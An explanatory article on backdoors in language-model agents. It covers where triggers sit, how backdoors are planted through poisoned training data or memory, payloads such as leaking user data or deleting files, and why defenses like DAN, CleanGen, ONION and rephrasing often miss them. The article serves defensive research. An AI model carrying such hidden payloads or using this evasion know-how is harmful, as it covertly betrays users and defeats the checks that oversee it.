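# How trigger location determines which defenses can detect backdoors in language-model agents

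## What is a backdoor in a language-model agent, and where can its trigger sit?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by running a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and chooses again until the task is done. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker arranged in advance. The agent works normally until a condition called the trigger appears in the text it reads, and then it carries out the attacker's chosen behavior, called the payload. A trigger can be a strange string of characters, an everyday word, a brand name or the user's city.

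Researchers first described backdoors in image classifiers, in 2017, and later in language models that answer a single prompt. In those models, the trigger was normally in the user's input. An agent reads far more text than its user typed, including web pages, tool results, records from earlier sessions, and standing instructions from the developer. A trigger can be in any of these, but most defenses inspect only one of them. The trigger's location therefore largely determines which defenses could detect it.

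### The agent loop

Much later work on agent backdoors builds on a framework from *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024). The paper's running example is a shopping agent whose user asks for a pair of size 10 black sneakers for less than 170 dollars. The agent writes a thought that it should search Amazon, runs the search and reads the results. It then picks a Puma pair at 120 to 160 dollars, which fits the request.

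In their notation $q$ is the user's request. At step $i$ the model writes a thought $t_i$ and takes an action $a_i$. Because the action usually follows directly from the thought, they treat the pair as one unit, $ta_i$. The environment then returns an observation $o_i$, here the search results. The whole loop fits on one line:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

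The agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions, which the model computes with its weights $\theta$. The subscript $<i$ means "from all earlier steps", $O$ is the environment, and $ta_N$ is the last step, which contains the final answer.

The model reads everything to the right of the vertical bar before it acts. At step 1, that text is only the request. By step 5, it also includes four earlier thoughts and actions and four observations, most of which were written by third parties on the internet. A trigger anywhere in this text can change what the model does next.

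Real agents read even more than this formula shows. In Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, the loop also has a memory. At each step $t$ the agent produces a plan $p_t$, retrieves some stored content $m_t$ and receives tool output $o_t$, and all three join the context $x$ that the model reads at the next step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

The context also holds the developer's system messages. This update rule never removes text, so a trigger that enters once can keep influencing later steps. With a GPT-based model, Feng and colleagues found that triggers persisted in about 44% of attacks that entered through planning, 60% through tools and 78% through memory.

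### What makes it a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored policy by cases. Write $x$ for everything the agent reads at a given step and $\tau$ for the trigger. Then

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(x) & \text{if } \tau \text{ appears in } x \\ \pi^{*}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the policy that does the user's task and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious one. The "otherwise" line matters as much as the first. An agent that misbehaved at random would fail ordinary testing, whereas a backdoored one passes. In their experiments the backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who watched only task success would have noticed nothing.

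A backdoor in a model's weights differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email and the model obeys it. The word "Adidas" in a list of search results can trigger a backdoor, but it isn't an instruction and has no harmful effect on a clean model. People often conflate the two attacks, and *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) treats "backdoor attacks on LLM agents" and "indirect prompt injection" as two names for the same thing.

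The distinction is harder to draw when the triggering text contains an instruction. In one attack by Boisvert and colleagues, the trigger was itself an injected command, so they measured how often the command worked on a model that had not gone through the poisoned training. It succeeded on 17% of tasks in τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents that use tools, and on 41% in WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents. After the poisoned training, the rates were 100% and about 92%, and the increase came from the change in the model's weights.

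### How the attacker plants it

To put a backdoor in a model's weights, an attacker has to influence training so that the model learns to link the trigger to the payload. Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. First, the attacker can contribute poisoned demonstrations to a training set. Second, the attacker can publish a base model that already contains the backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Third, the attacker can use websites or tools they control to mislead a "teacher" agent. Developers often record a strong teacher as it browses websites and uses tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. The misled teacher's bad behavior then enters the recordings without the attacker touching the data set.

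An attacker can instead leave the model unchanged and plant text for it to read, as in AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024). Many agents keep a store of past cases and, for each new request, fetch the most similar ones to use as examples. AgentPoison adds a few malicious cases containing a trigger phrase to this store. They have no effect until a request contains the same phrase. Because of the shared phrase, the retrieval system then fetches them, and the unmodified model imitates them.

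*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, reports that attackers have also put dormant payloads in skills (reusable instruction files), workflows, tools and chat templates. Microsoft (2026) found companies using a similar technique commercially, by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a user clicks the button, the hidden instruction is meant to add a line to the memory of the user's AI assistant, telling it to trust the company or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A shopping agent with a line like that about a shoe brand in its memory would behave normally until a user asked it for shoes.

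An attacker can plant a backdoor long before it is triggered. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 31 took effect only when the agent later recalled the planted content. They conclude that a scan of a single exchange can miss such attacks. On the day of planting, there is only a record to scan, with no request next to it, and the later request looks like an ordinary question.

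### Query-Attack, Observation-Attack and Thought-Attack

Yang and colleagues divided agent backdoors into three forms, all planted in the weights, and the sneaker example shows how they differ.

In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In one example, the word "sneakers" sets off the backdoor, and the agent adds "Adidas" to its first search. It sees only Adidas shoes and buys a pair, although a Puma pair was the better choice. The payload can also begin at a later step. In another example, a user asks the agent to delete one file in a folder. The agent lists the folder's contents as normal, then decides to delete everything in it.

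In an Observation-Attack, the request is clean and the agent's first search is normal. The trigger is the name "Adidas" in the search results. The agent buys an Adidas pair without weighing the alternatives if one appears, and otherwise shops normally. Since the agent must act before it can observe anything, the payload cannot appear in the first step.

A Thought-Attack changes only how the agent reaches its final answer, and the answer stays correct. For example, the agent searches eBay because the attacker wants it to, and returns the same pair of Pumas that an agent without the backdoor would have found. An attacker might do this to eavesdrop. If the attacker owns the favored tool, a single call to it is enough to reveal what the user is doing.

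The name "Thought-Attack" describes where the payload appears, though later writers sometimes read all three names as trigger locations. Yang and colleagues' training formula for the Thought-Attack marks no trigger. In their experiment, the backdoored agent had to use one particular translation service whenever the user asked for a translation, so the trigger was the topic of the request, the same location as in a Query-Attack. A filter on requests would at least have received the text containing the trigger, while a check on the final translation would have found nothing wrong.

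If we classify trigger location and payload location separately, we find a combination that this scheme does not name, in which the trigger sits in an observation and the payload is confined to the intermediate steps. Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated this combination in their tool-use experiments. The trigger arrived in data that a tool returned, and the agent made an extra call that sent the user's personal details to an outside server, then completed the customer's order correctly. In such a run, both the request and the final answer look innocent.

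### Memory and system context

A trigger can also sit in memory, where a recalled record sets off the payload. Suppose the shopping agent has a backdoor in its weights that responds to "Adidas", and a note in its memory from last month says that the user once returned a pair of Adidas shoes. Recalling the note brings the word into the context, even though neither today's request nor today's search results mention the brand. AgentPoison is usually classified as a memory attack, but only its payload is in memory, and its trigger is in the request.

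System context is the text that the developer or platform supplies before the conversation starts, such as instructions, tool descriptions, or the user's location. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) list it as one place where a trigger may appear. Their triggers include city names and a range of network addresses.

The table sorts these examples by the three separate questions.

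| Backdoor | Planting route | Trigger location | Where the payload shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | Weights | Request | Actions and final answer |
| Observation-Attack | Weights | Observation | Later actions and final answer |
| Thought-Attack, as tested | Weights | Request (its topic) | Choice of tool; answer stays correct |
| Data leak in a customer-service agent | Weights | Observation | One extra tool call; task still succeeds |
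| AgentPoison | Stored content (memory) | Request | The agent's action, copied from the planted case |
| City or network-address backdoor | Weights | System context, among others | A harmful tool call, such as a money transfer |

Published classifications do not always separate the part of the agent that is compromised from the location of the trigger. Feng and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the agent's work that the attacker compromises: planning, memory or tools. This is sensible for studying how an attack spreads, but it puts AgentPoison under memory even though its trigger comes in with the request, and it puts BadAgent, a weight backdoor from 2024, under planning. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a passive version of BadAgent, whose trigger is an observation, for attackers who cannot reach the agent's input but can influence its environment.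 A defender who chose a defense by category name could end up checking text that does not contain the trigger.

### What a defense needs in order to catch a backdoor

A defense can catch a backdoor only if it inspects the relevant text or behavior and distinguishes it from harmless material before the harm happens.

Trigger location most directly affects whether a defense has access to the trigger. An input filter that checks the user's request cannot detect an Observation-Attack, however good the filter is, because the request is exactly what an honest customer would write. A defense without access to the trigger may still succeed if it can inspect the payload, such as the odd purchase or the extra tool call, so payload location needs its own column.

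A defense can read the text containing a trigger and still not recognize the trigger. Words as common in shopping as "sneakers" and "Adidas" can serve as triggers, and Yang and colleagues point out that ordinary users then set off the backdoor without any help from the attacker. Payloads can look ordinary too. Boisvert and colleagues had two guard models inspect both the observations and the chosen actions of a backdoored customer-service agent, and the attack still succeeded every time. They explain that an action is rarely malicious in itself. For example, sending a customer's address to another system can be part of the agent's job or a theft, and telling which requires knowing the user's goal and the history of the run.

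The longer a check waits, the more history it has to work with, but the less harm it can prevent. A user can return the wrong sneakers after a run, but can't retrieve an address that was sent to an attacker's server. A check on the complete trajectory after the run has the most history but is too late to stop a leak, though it may protect the next user. Checks can also come too early. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment.

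### How researchers score attacks and defenses

Three measures recur in the experiments. Take 1,000 runs of the shopping agent, 100 with the trigger and 900 without.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered runs in which the agent carries out the payload. If the agent buys the attacker's brand in 80 of 100 triggered runs, the ASR is 80%. If a detector stops 50 of those 80 purchases, 30 still get through and the ASR falls to 30%.

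The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. If it flags 45 of the 900 clean runs, the FPR is 5%. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false in real use, where triggers are likely to be much rarer than in a test. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains the trigger. In 100,000 runs, the same detector would correctly flag 50 of the 100 triggered runs and wrongly flag 4,995 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A high detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the FPR. For example, Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that caught every triggered task but also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks.

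Many detectors give each run a suspicion score and let the operator choose the cutoff. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the scores without fixing a cutoff. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. For example, if three triggered runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean runs score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, there are twelve pairs to compare. The 0.9 run scores higher than all four clean runs, the 0.6 run higher than three, and the 0.4 run higher than two. The triggered run therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, and the AUROC is 75%.

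A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly in use. In this example, avoiding all false alarms requires a cutoff above 0.7, which misses two of the three triggered runs. Yang and colleagues therefore also report a false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered samples that pass as clean when the cutoff is set to wrongly flag 5% of clean validation samples. In studies that score a detector this way, the false acceptance rate serves as the ASR.

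ASR figures from different studies are not always comparable because researchers count different events as success. For the translation backdoor, Yang and colleagues kept two counts, one of runs that used only the attacker's service and one of runs that called it at least once. Chen and colleagues report that AgentPoison got its planted cases retrieved 82% of the time but achieved its full effect only 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues add a false-trigger rate, the share of runs without the trigger in which the agent still carries out the payload. This rate describes the backdoor and is unrelated to a detector's FPR. Huang and colleagues' backdoors reached an ASR of about 100% with a false-trigger rate of 0%, so a tester who never happened on the trigger would see no misbehavior.

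## Does moving the trigger from the request to an observation make it harder to detect?

In the most direct comparison so far, Yang and colleagues found that a detector separated triggered runs from clean ones less well when the trigger was in an observation than when it was in the user's request. They used the same model and shopping task for both locations. However, the detector was too weak at both locations to offer much protection. A larger benchmark from 2026 compares attacks on different parts of an agent, but it mostly measures how often attacks succeed rather than how easily a defender can detect them.

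### The WebShop comparison

Yang and colleagues ran their test in 2024 on WebShop, a simulated online store, with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. They trained the model on about 1,900 example trajectories from six kinds of agent task, including 351 from WebShop, and added up to 50 poisoned shopping trajectories. They used the two backdoors from the sneaker example, one triggered by "sneakers" in the request and the other by "Adidas" in the search results, and tested each on 100 requests for sneakers.

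| Poisoned trajectories | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, trigger in request | 37% | 51% | 73% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR, trigger in observation | 17% | 48% | 49% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

The observation trigger worked less often than the request trigger at every level of poisoning. Yang and colleagues conclude that models learn to respond to a trigger less easily when it appears in an observation.

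The true gap at 50 trajectories may be wider than 22 points. Models without the backdoor scored an "ASR" of 0% on the request test but 7% to 9% on the observation test, because they sometimes chose Adidas on their own. The two tests also use different sets of requests. An observation trigger can only work if a normal search returns Adidas sneakers, so the observation test includes only requests for which it did.

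In two further experiments, the request trigger again worked more often, but the gap varied a lot. With a broader set of trigger words, including shirts and boots, the rates were 68% for requests and 61% for observations. With about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations added to the training data, the rates were 99% and 64%.

The observation backdoor was less reliable than the request backdoor, but Yang and colleagues found that agents with it generally did better on ordinary tasks. They suggest that a request backdoor teaches the model to write an abnormal first thought, which can affect unrelated tasks, whereas an observation backdoor doesn't change the first thought. A developer looking for a drop in ordinary performance would therefore find an observation backdoor slightly harder to detect.

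### How DAN works

Yang and colleagues tested whether a defender could detect these backdoors with DAN (distance-based anomaly score), a detector from research on text classifiers. They had few alternatives, and even in 2026, Xu and colleagues describe dedicated backdoor defenses for agents as "comparatively scarce".

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022; a different Chen from the first author of AgentPoison) introduced DAN, which checks the model's hidden states rather than looking for suspicious words. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. In a backdoored classifier, inputs with the trigger tend to produce hidden states far from those of ordinary inputs, even when the text looks harmless.

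The defender first runs a small set of clean examples through the model and records the hidden states at each layer. For a new input $x$, DAN then measures how far its hidden state $f_i(x)$ at layer $i$ lies from the clean ones:

$$M_i(x) = \min_j \; \big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)^{\top}\, \Sigma_i^{-1}\, \big(f_i(x)-c_i^j\big)$$

Here $c_i^j$ is the average hidden state of clean examples in class $j$, such as "positive review", and the minimum selects the nearest class. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes how much clean examples vary in each direction. This measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean examples vary little. Suppose clean hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. A new input 5 units from the class average along the first direction scores $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$, which is unremarkable, while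 one 5 units away along the second scores $(5/1)^2 = 25$.

The layer that gives a trigger away differs from attack to attack. For one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, the distance had an AUROC of 99% at the sixth of twelve layers and 52%, close to guessing, at the last. DAN therefore puts the layers on a common scale and takes the largest value:

$$S_{\text{DAN}}(x) = \max_i \; \frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

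where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances for clean examples at layer $i$. Each input needs only one pass through the model, so the check is cheap.

DAN worked well on the classifiers Chen and colleagues designed it for. They attacked BERT, an older language model, in six ways on three data sets of reviews and tweets. With the cutoff set to reject 5% of clean validation examples, DAN missed on average 0.5%, 3.1% and 9.5% of the poisoned inputs on the three sets. It also worked fairly well in three tests where they trained backdoors specifically to keep the hidden states close to the clean ones, missing between 0% and about 10% of the poisoned inputs.

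### DAN on the shopping agent

An agent writes several long thoughts per run rather than sorting text into a few classes, and the defender doesn't know which thoughts the backdoor will affect. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the DAN score from the agent's thoughts in two settings. In the first, the defender didn't know when the trigger appeared and had to check every thought. In the second, the defender knew the round, an assumption Yang and colleagues call impractical, and checked only the thought right after the trigger. In each setting, they used either the hidden state of the thought's last token (a word or piece of a word) or the average hidden state of all its tokens.

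| Setting | AUROC, request | AUROC, observation | False acceptance, request | False acceptance, observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round unknown, last token | 74% | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| Round unknown, average | 74% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Round known, last token | 81% | 68% | 83% | 100% |
| Round known, average | 82% | 69% | 91% | 100% |

In all four comparisons, AUROC is 9 to 13 points higher for the request trigger than for the observation trigger. DAN computes its score inside the model after the model has processed everything, so it had access to both triggers in this test, and lack of access doesn't explain why the observation trigger was harder to detect.

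At a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of clean validation samples, the false acceptance rates are much worse than the AUROCs suggest. A detector that flagged 5% of samples at random would miss 95% of the triggered ones. When the round was unknown, DAN did no better than this for request triggers and slightly worse for observation triggers. It beat random flagging only against the request trigger, and only when the defender already knew the round. A detector can have an AUROC of 62% and still catch nothing at this cutoff, because AUROC averages over all cutoffs. Triggered samples scored a little higher than typical clean ones, but never as high as the most unusual clean ones.

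The comparison could still understate how detectable the observation trigger is. At 50 poisoned trajectories, the observation backdoor did not fire in 22% of its test runs. In those runs the agent may well have written a normal thought, leaving little for a detector that examines thoughts to find. If such runs counted as triggered, they would lower the detection score for the observation trigger but not for the request trigger, since the request backdoor always fired. In the classifier tests, Chen and colleagues counted only poisoned inputs that the model assigned to the attacker's target class. Yang and colleagues do not state whether they excluded runs in which the backdoor failed.

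A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that they did count those runs and that DAN could only guess on them, with an AUROC of 50%. If $a$ is the AUROC on the runs where the backdoor fired, the reported figure is a weighted average:

$$0.78\,a + 0.22 \times 50\% = 61.6\%$$

This gives $a \approx 65\%$ when the round is unknown and 73% when it is known, compared with 74% and 81% for the request trigger. If the backdoor accounted for only about 70% of the runs, because a clean model would have made some of the Adidas purchases anyway, the observation figures rise to about 67% and 76%, still below the request figures. Counting failed attacks could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. It also cannot explain the false acceptance rate of 100%, because every triggered sample passed, including those in which the backdoor fired.

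Yang and colleagues attribute DAN's poor results to the length and variety of an agent's thoughts, in which the payload may be only a short phrase. That applies to both trigger locations, but the request backdoor is probably easier to detect because it changes the first search, when clean agents all do much the same thing and "Search for Adidas sneakers" stands out. By the time an observation trigger appears, clean agents are also naming brands and choosing products, so a thought about buying an Adidas pair looks ordinary. Some of the gap may be chance, since the comparison used one small model, one task and about 100 test requests per attack.

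More recent work suggests that someone who knows the trigger can recognize its effect on the model's hidden states, whether it appears in the request or in an observation. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three much newer models by rewriting fewer than ten neurons, and the attack worked with triggers in both requests and tool outputs. Each rewritten neuron computes a score from the hidden state and is meant to fire only when that score is positive, so the backdoor works only if the trigger changes the hidden state recognizably. But the attacker chooses the trigger and fits the neurons on examples with and without it, while a defender using DAN has only clean examples and must treat anything unusual as suspicious.

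### Success rates by stage in BackdoorAgent

The BackdoorAgent benchmark, by Feng and colleagues, covers far more models and attacks than the WebShop test. It runs seven published attacks: BadChain and BadAgent on planning, PoisonedRAG, TrojanRAG and AgentPoison on memory, and AdvAgent and DemonAgent on tools. For each attack, the framework alters one stage's output, such as a plan, a retrieved record or a tool result, and leaves the other stages alone.

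The agents did four kinds of task, and Feng and colleagues list the attacker's goal for each in the preprint's appendix. The attacker wants a question-answering agent to give a particular wrong answer, a coding agent to run a destructive operation such as deleting a database, a web agent to buy the wrong item, and a driving agent to do something unsafe such as stopping suddenly.

The table gives the average ASR for each stage and model family. For memory, it also shows how ASR depends on the poisoning ratio, the share of the memory store that the attacker has poisoned.

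| Model family | Planning | Tools | Memory, 10% poisoned | Memory, 20% poisoned | Memory, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 60.28% | 53.06% | 77.97% | 97.72% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 48.98% | 50.39% | 75.39% | 97.00% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 54.45% | 33.25% | 55.45% | 86.75% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 42.20% | 21.84% | 38.91% | 70.83% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 23.07% | – | 54.82% | – |

The paper's abstract describes the GPT figures of 43.58%, 77.97% and 60.28% as rates of "trigger persistence". They are the average ASRs in this table, so they measure how often the attacker got the intended behavior, not how long a trigger stayed in the context.

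Feng and colleagues conclude that memory is the most vulnerable stage for nearly all model families. That ranking depends on the 20% poisoning ratio, which is a lot of records for an attacker to plant in a large memory store. At 10%, memory attacks succeeded less often than tool attacks on GPT models, and less often than any other attack on Qwen and DeepSeek models. At 50%, they succeeded far more often than the other attacks on every model family.

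The stages differ in their attacks as well as their location. The GPT averages cover two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and three of the four tasks, since web results are reported separately. The planning average comes from BadChain alone. The tools average combines AdvAgent, which succeeded about 88% of the time, with DemonAgent, which succeeded about 33% of the time on the same models and tasks. That 55-point gap within one stage is larger than the 34-point gap between the highest and lowest stage averages. Replacing DemonAgent with an attack as strong as AdvAgent would have raised the tools average above the memory average.

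The task matters at least as much. DemonAgent succeeded in about 4% of coding runs on the two GPT models, but in 62% and 83% of driving runs. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, BadChain succeeded in 1% of coding runs and 97% of web runs. On the web task, each memory attack succeeded in only 4% to 9% of runs on GPT-4o mini, so including that task would have lowered the memory average considerably.

The stages came in the same order when Feng and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5.2, so the order does not seem to be specific to small models. Averaged in the same way, the larger model's results are about 36% for planning, 58% for tools and 71% for memory. But it faced the same attacks, so these results don't separate the effect of location from the effect of attack strength either. To separate them, researchers would have to keep an attack's payload and strength fixed and move only its trigger, as Yang and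 colleagues roughly did.

A successful attack often left the agent's ordinary work intact. When AgentPoison targeted GPT-4o mini on coding tasks, it achieved an ASR of 98%, while task accuracy fell only from 59% to 57%. However, in tests with GPT-4o, memory attacks increased the agent's token use more than planning or tool attacks did, because the agent kept retrieving and rereading the poisoned content. Feng and colleagues treat this as a disadvantage for the attacker. It might also be a weak sign of an attack, though they did not test it as one.

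### Token probabilities as a warning sign

Feng and colleagues' only test of detection used an idea from CleanGen, a defense for chatbots that Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, designed to work without any knowledge of the trigger. It runs a second language model, the reference model, alongside the suspect one. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model proposes, CleanGen compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

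$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses one from the reference model instead. Suppose a backdoored shopping agent assigns "Adidas" a probability of 90% as the next word, and the reference model assigns it 3%. The ratio is 30, so CleanGen replaces the word. The reference model may be weaker than the suspect model, and may even have its own backdoor, as long as a different attacker planted it.

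Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five chatbot backdoors, all in the model's weights, and it cut attack success rates of between 20% and 77% to 3% or less. Generating each token took about 1.3 times as long on average. Since CleanGen compares what the models are about to write, the trigger's location should in principle make no difference.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the signal the defense relies on was present in agents, but did not run the full defense on them. They compared the probabilities of payload tokens with those of other tokens in the driving, question-answering and coding tasks. Payload tokens had higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled the agent. A detector based on a comparison with a reference model did only modestly better than guessing. They explain that an agent's malicious behavior may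 come several steps after the trigger, mixed with normal reasoning, retrieved text and tool results, which dilutes the signal.

The explanation is simpler for attacks that don't change the model's weights. CleanGen relies on a difference between two models, and a planted record or tool result affects both. If the shopping agent retrieves a record of a past case where Adidas was the right choice, a clean reference model that reads the same record will also predict "Adidas" as the next word. It might give the word a probability of 60%, compared with the agent's 90%. That is a ratio of 1.5, far below the cutoff of 20.

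Despite this weak result, CleanGen could therefore still work on an agent with a backdoor in its weights, because the reference model would not have learned to link the trigger to the payload. The result also doesn't show whether one trigger location is harder to detect than another, because Feng and colleagues combined all their tasks and attack types into a single detection curve.

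## What can a filter on the user's request catch?

An input filter checks or rewrites the user's request before the agent reads it. It is easy to add because it needs no access to the agent's weights or tools. Most of the available filters come from earlier work on text classifiers and chatbots. In tests, these filters caught many triggers that looked out of place, such as a meaningless pair of letters, but mostly missed triggers that the user had a reason to type.

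### Deleting words that don't fit

Early attackers usually inserted their triggers into finished sentences, where they read badly. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter on this weakness. It deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, and it measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model gives the text a high probability. For a sentence $s$ of $n$ words,

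$$\text{PPL}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ln P(w_k\mid w_{<k})\Big)$$

where $P(w_k\mid w_{<k})$ is the probability of each word given the words before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words.

ONION first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It then deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the word a suspicion score:

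$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

The filter scores each word by how much the sentence's perplexity falls when that word is removed. It deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest on. In Qi and colleagues' example, "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". Suppose the sentence has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 90 without "cf" and rises to 420 without "really". Then "cf" scores 310 and "really" scores −20, so a threshold of 100 removes "cf" and keeps "really".

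Qi and colleagues tested ONION on classifiers of movie reviews, tweets and news. It lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. For one rare-word attack on movie reviews, ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 sentences, and the attack succeeded on all 222. It also succeeded on 18% of the other 690. Some of those successes were probably ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also got about 9% of clean reviews wrong.

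ONION can catch both rare and common trigger words. On BERT, averaged over the three data sets, it lowered the attack success rate by 52 points for rare trigger words and by 72 points for very common ones. The attackers had inserted the common words at random, so they didn't fit the sentence either. The drop was smallest, at 43 points, when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, because deleting one word of a fluent sentence doesn't make the surrounding text read better.

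ONION also deletes harmless words, about 0.6 per clean movie review, and most of them are rare. In one review it removed "screen" along with the trigger, and the classifier's answer didn't change. Such deletions are riskier in a request to an agent, where the rare words are often file names, product codes or surnames. Without one of them, the agent may do the wrong task.

### Ordinary words as triggers

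The same calculation fails on the shopping agent. Deleting the trigger "sneakers" from "I need black sneakers in size 10" makes the sentence less natural and raises its perplexity, so ONION probably gives the trigger a negative suspicion score.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on three agents with backdoors in their weights. (Li is not the first author of *CleanGen*, who has the same surname.) An operating-system agent deleted text files when the request contained ".txt", a database agent deleted rows when it contained "update", and a shopping agent bought Adidas when it contained "sneaker". They scored the words of each request with GPT-2 and ranked them from most to least suspicious, starting at index 0. The old trigger "cf" had an average index of 0, so it always came first. The natural triggers had an average index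 of 20.9 ± 11.2, so ONION would typically have had to delete about twenty other words, and with them most of the request, before reaching the trigger.

This test measures only the ranking. Li and colleagues did not run ONION in front of the agents and count the attacks that got through, and an average index also depends on the length of the requests. But when a filter ranks the trigger behind twenty harmless words, any threshold that removes the trigger also removes those words, so a full test would be unlikely to show that the filter works.

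A 2026 study, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, shows the same divide on a chat model. It compares a backdoor that needs the inserted words "instantly" and "frankly" with one that responds to an emotional style of writing. The researchers set ONION's threshold to give false positives on 5% of clean data, then measured the attack success rate on Llama 2 with and without the filter.

| Test data | Inserted words, no filter | Inserted words, ONION | Emotional style, no filter | Emotional style, ONION |
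|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 90% | 12% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| News topics | 97% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Question types | 98% | 49% | 100% | 100% |

ONION found many instances of "instantly" and "frankly", even though they are everyday words, because they appeared in the wrong place. An emotional style is spread over the whole sentence, so no single deletion removes it. The style also doesn't depend much on visible marks such as capital letters and exclamation points. After these marks were normalized, the backdoor still worked 93% of the time.

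### Rephrasing the request

A defender can instead paraphrase the whole request, which may remove the trigger. The defender doesn't have to identify the trigger first, and paraphrasing can break up phrases as well as single words.

Li and colleagues had each agent rephrase the user's request before acting on it. They tested two versions of every backdoor: a "thought-action" version, whose payload appears in both the agent's written thought and its action, and an "action-only" version, whose payload appears only in the action. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with rephrasing.

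| Agent and backdoor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, thought-action | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| Operating system, action-only | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Database, thought-action | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Database, action-only | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Shopping, thought-action | 92% | 97% | 84% |
| Shopping, action-only | 89% | 98% | 93% |

Rephrasing did little for the database and shopping agents. The thought-action backdoor on the operating-system task had lower attack success rates, 46% to 58%, but rephrasing may not be the reason. Both operating-system backdoors use the same trigger, ".txt", so if rephrasing had removed it, the action-only backdoor's rates should have fallen too. The comparison also doesn't include an undefended agent, and the thought-action backdoor may have been less reliable even without rephrasing. With the stronger GPT-4o, the attack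 success rate on the operating-system task was 61%.

Li and colleagues say rewriting fails here because the trigger is part of what the user wants, which a faithful rewrite has to keep. In their example, a user asks for every occurrence of "error" in the file /etc/system.txt. A rewrite without ".txt" would name a different file. Similarly, a rewrite of the sneaker order can say "trainers", but it must still ask for that kind of shoe.

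The result for "update" is more puzzling. At least 97% of the attacks survived rephrasing, even though "change" or "modify" could usually replace the word. The agents may have kept "update" when they rephrased, or the backdoor may have learned to respond to the word's meaning as well as its spelling. The ASR alone isn't enough to tell which.

The reported false positive rate for rephrasing is 0% throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to clean requests that contained no trigger words, but rephrasing can't raise false alarms because it raises no alarms at all. Its real drawback would be rewrites that change the task, which the false positive rate doesn't measure.

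### Phrase triggers in Agent Security Bench

Rephrasing should work better when the trigger is unrelated to the task, since a rewrite can then drop it without changing the task. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests covering ten kinds of agent, includes such a backdoor, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker, who might be a hired prompt writer, adds example plans to the system prompt. These pair a certain phrase with a call to the attacker's tool, and the model imitates them when the phrase appears in a user's request. The trigger is therefore in the request, even though the backdoor is in the system prompt.

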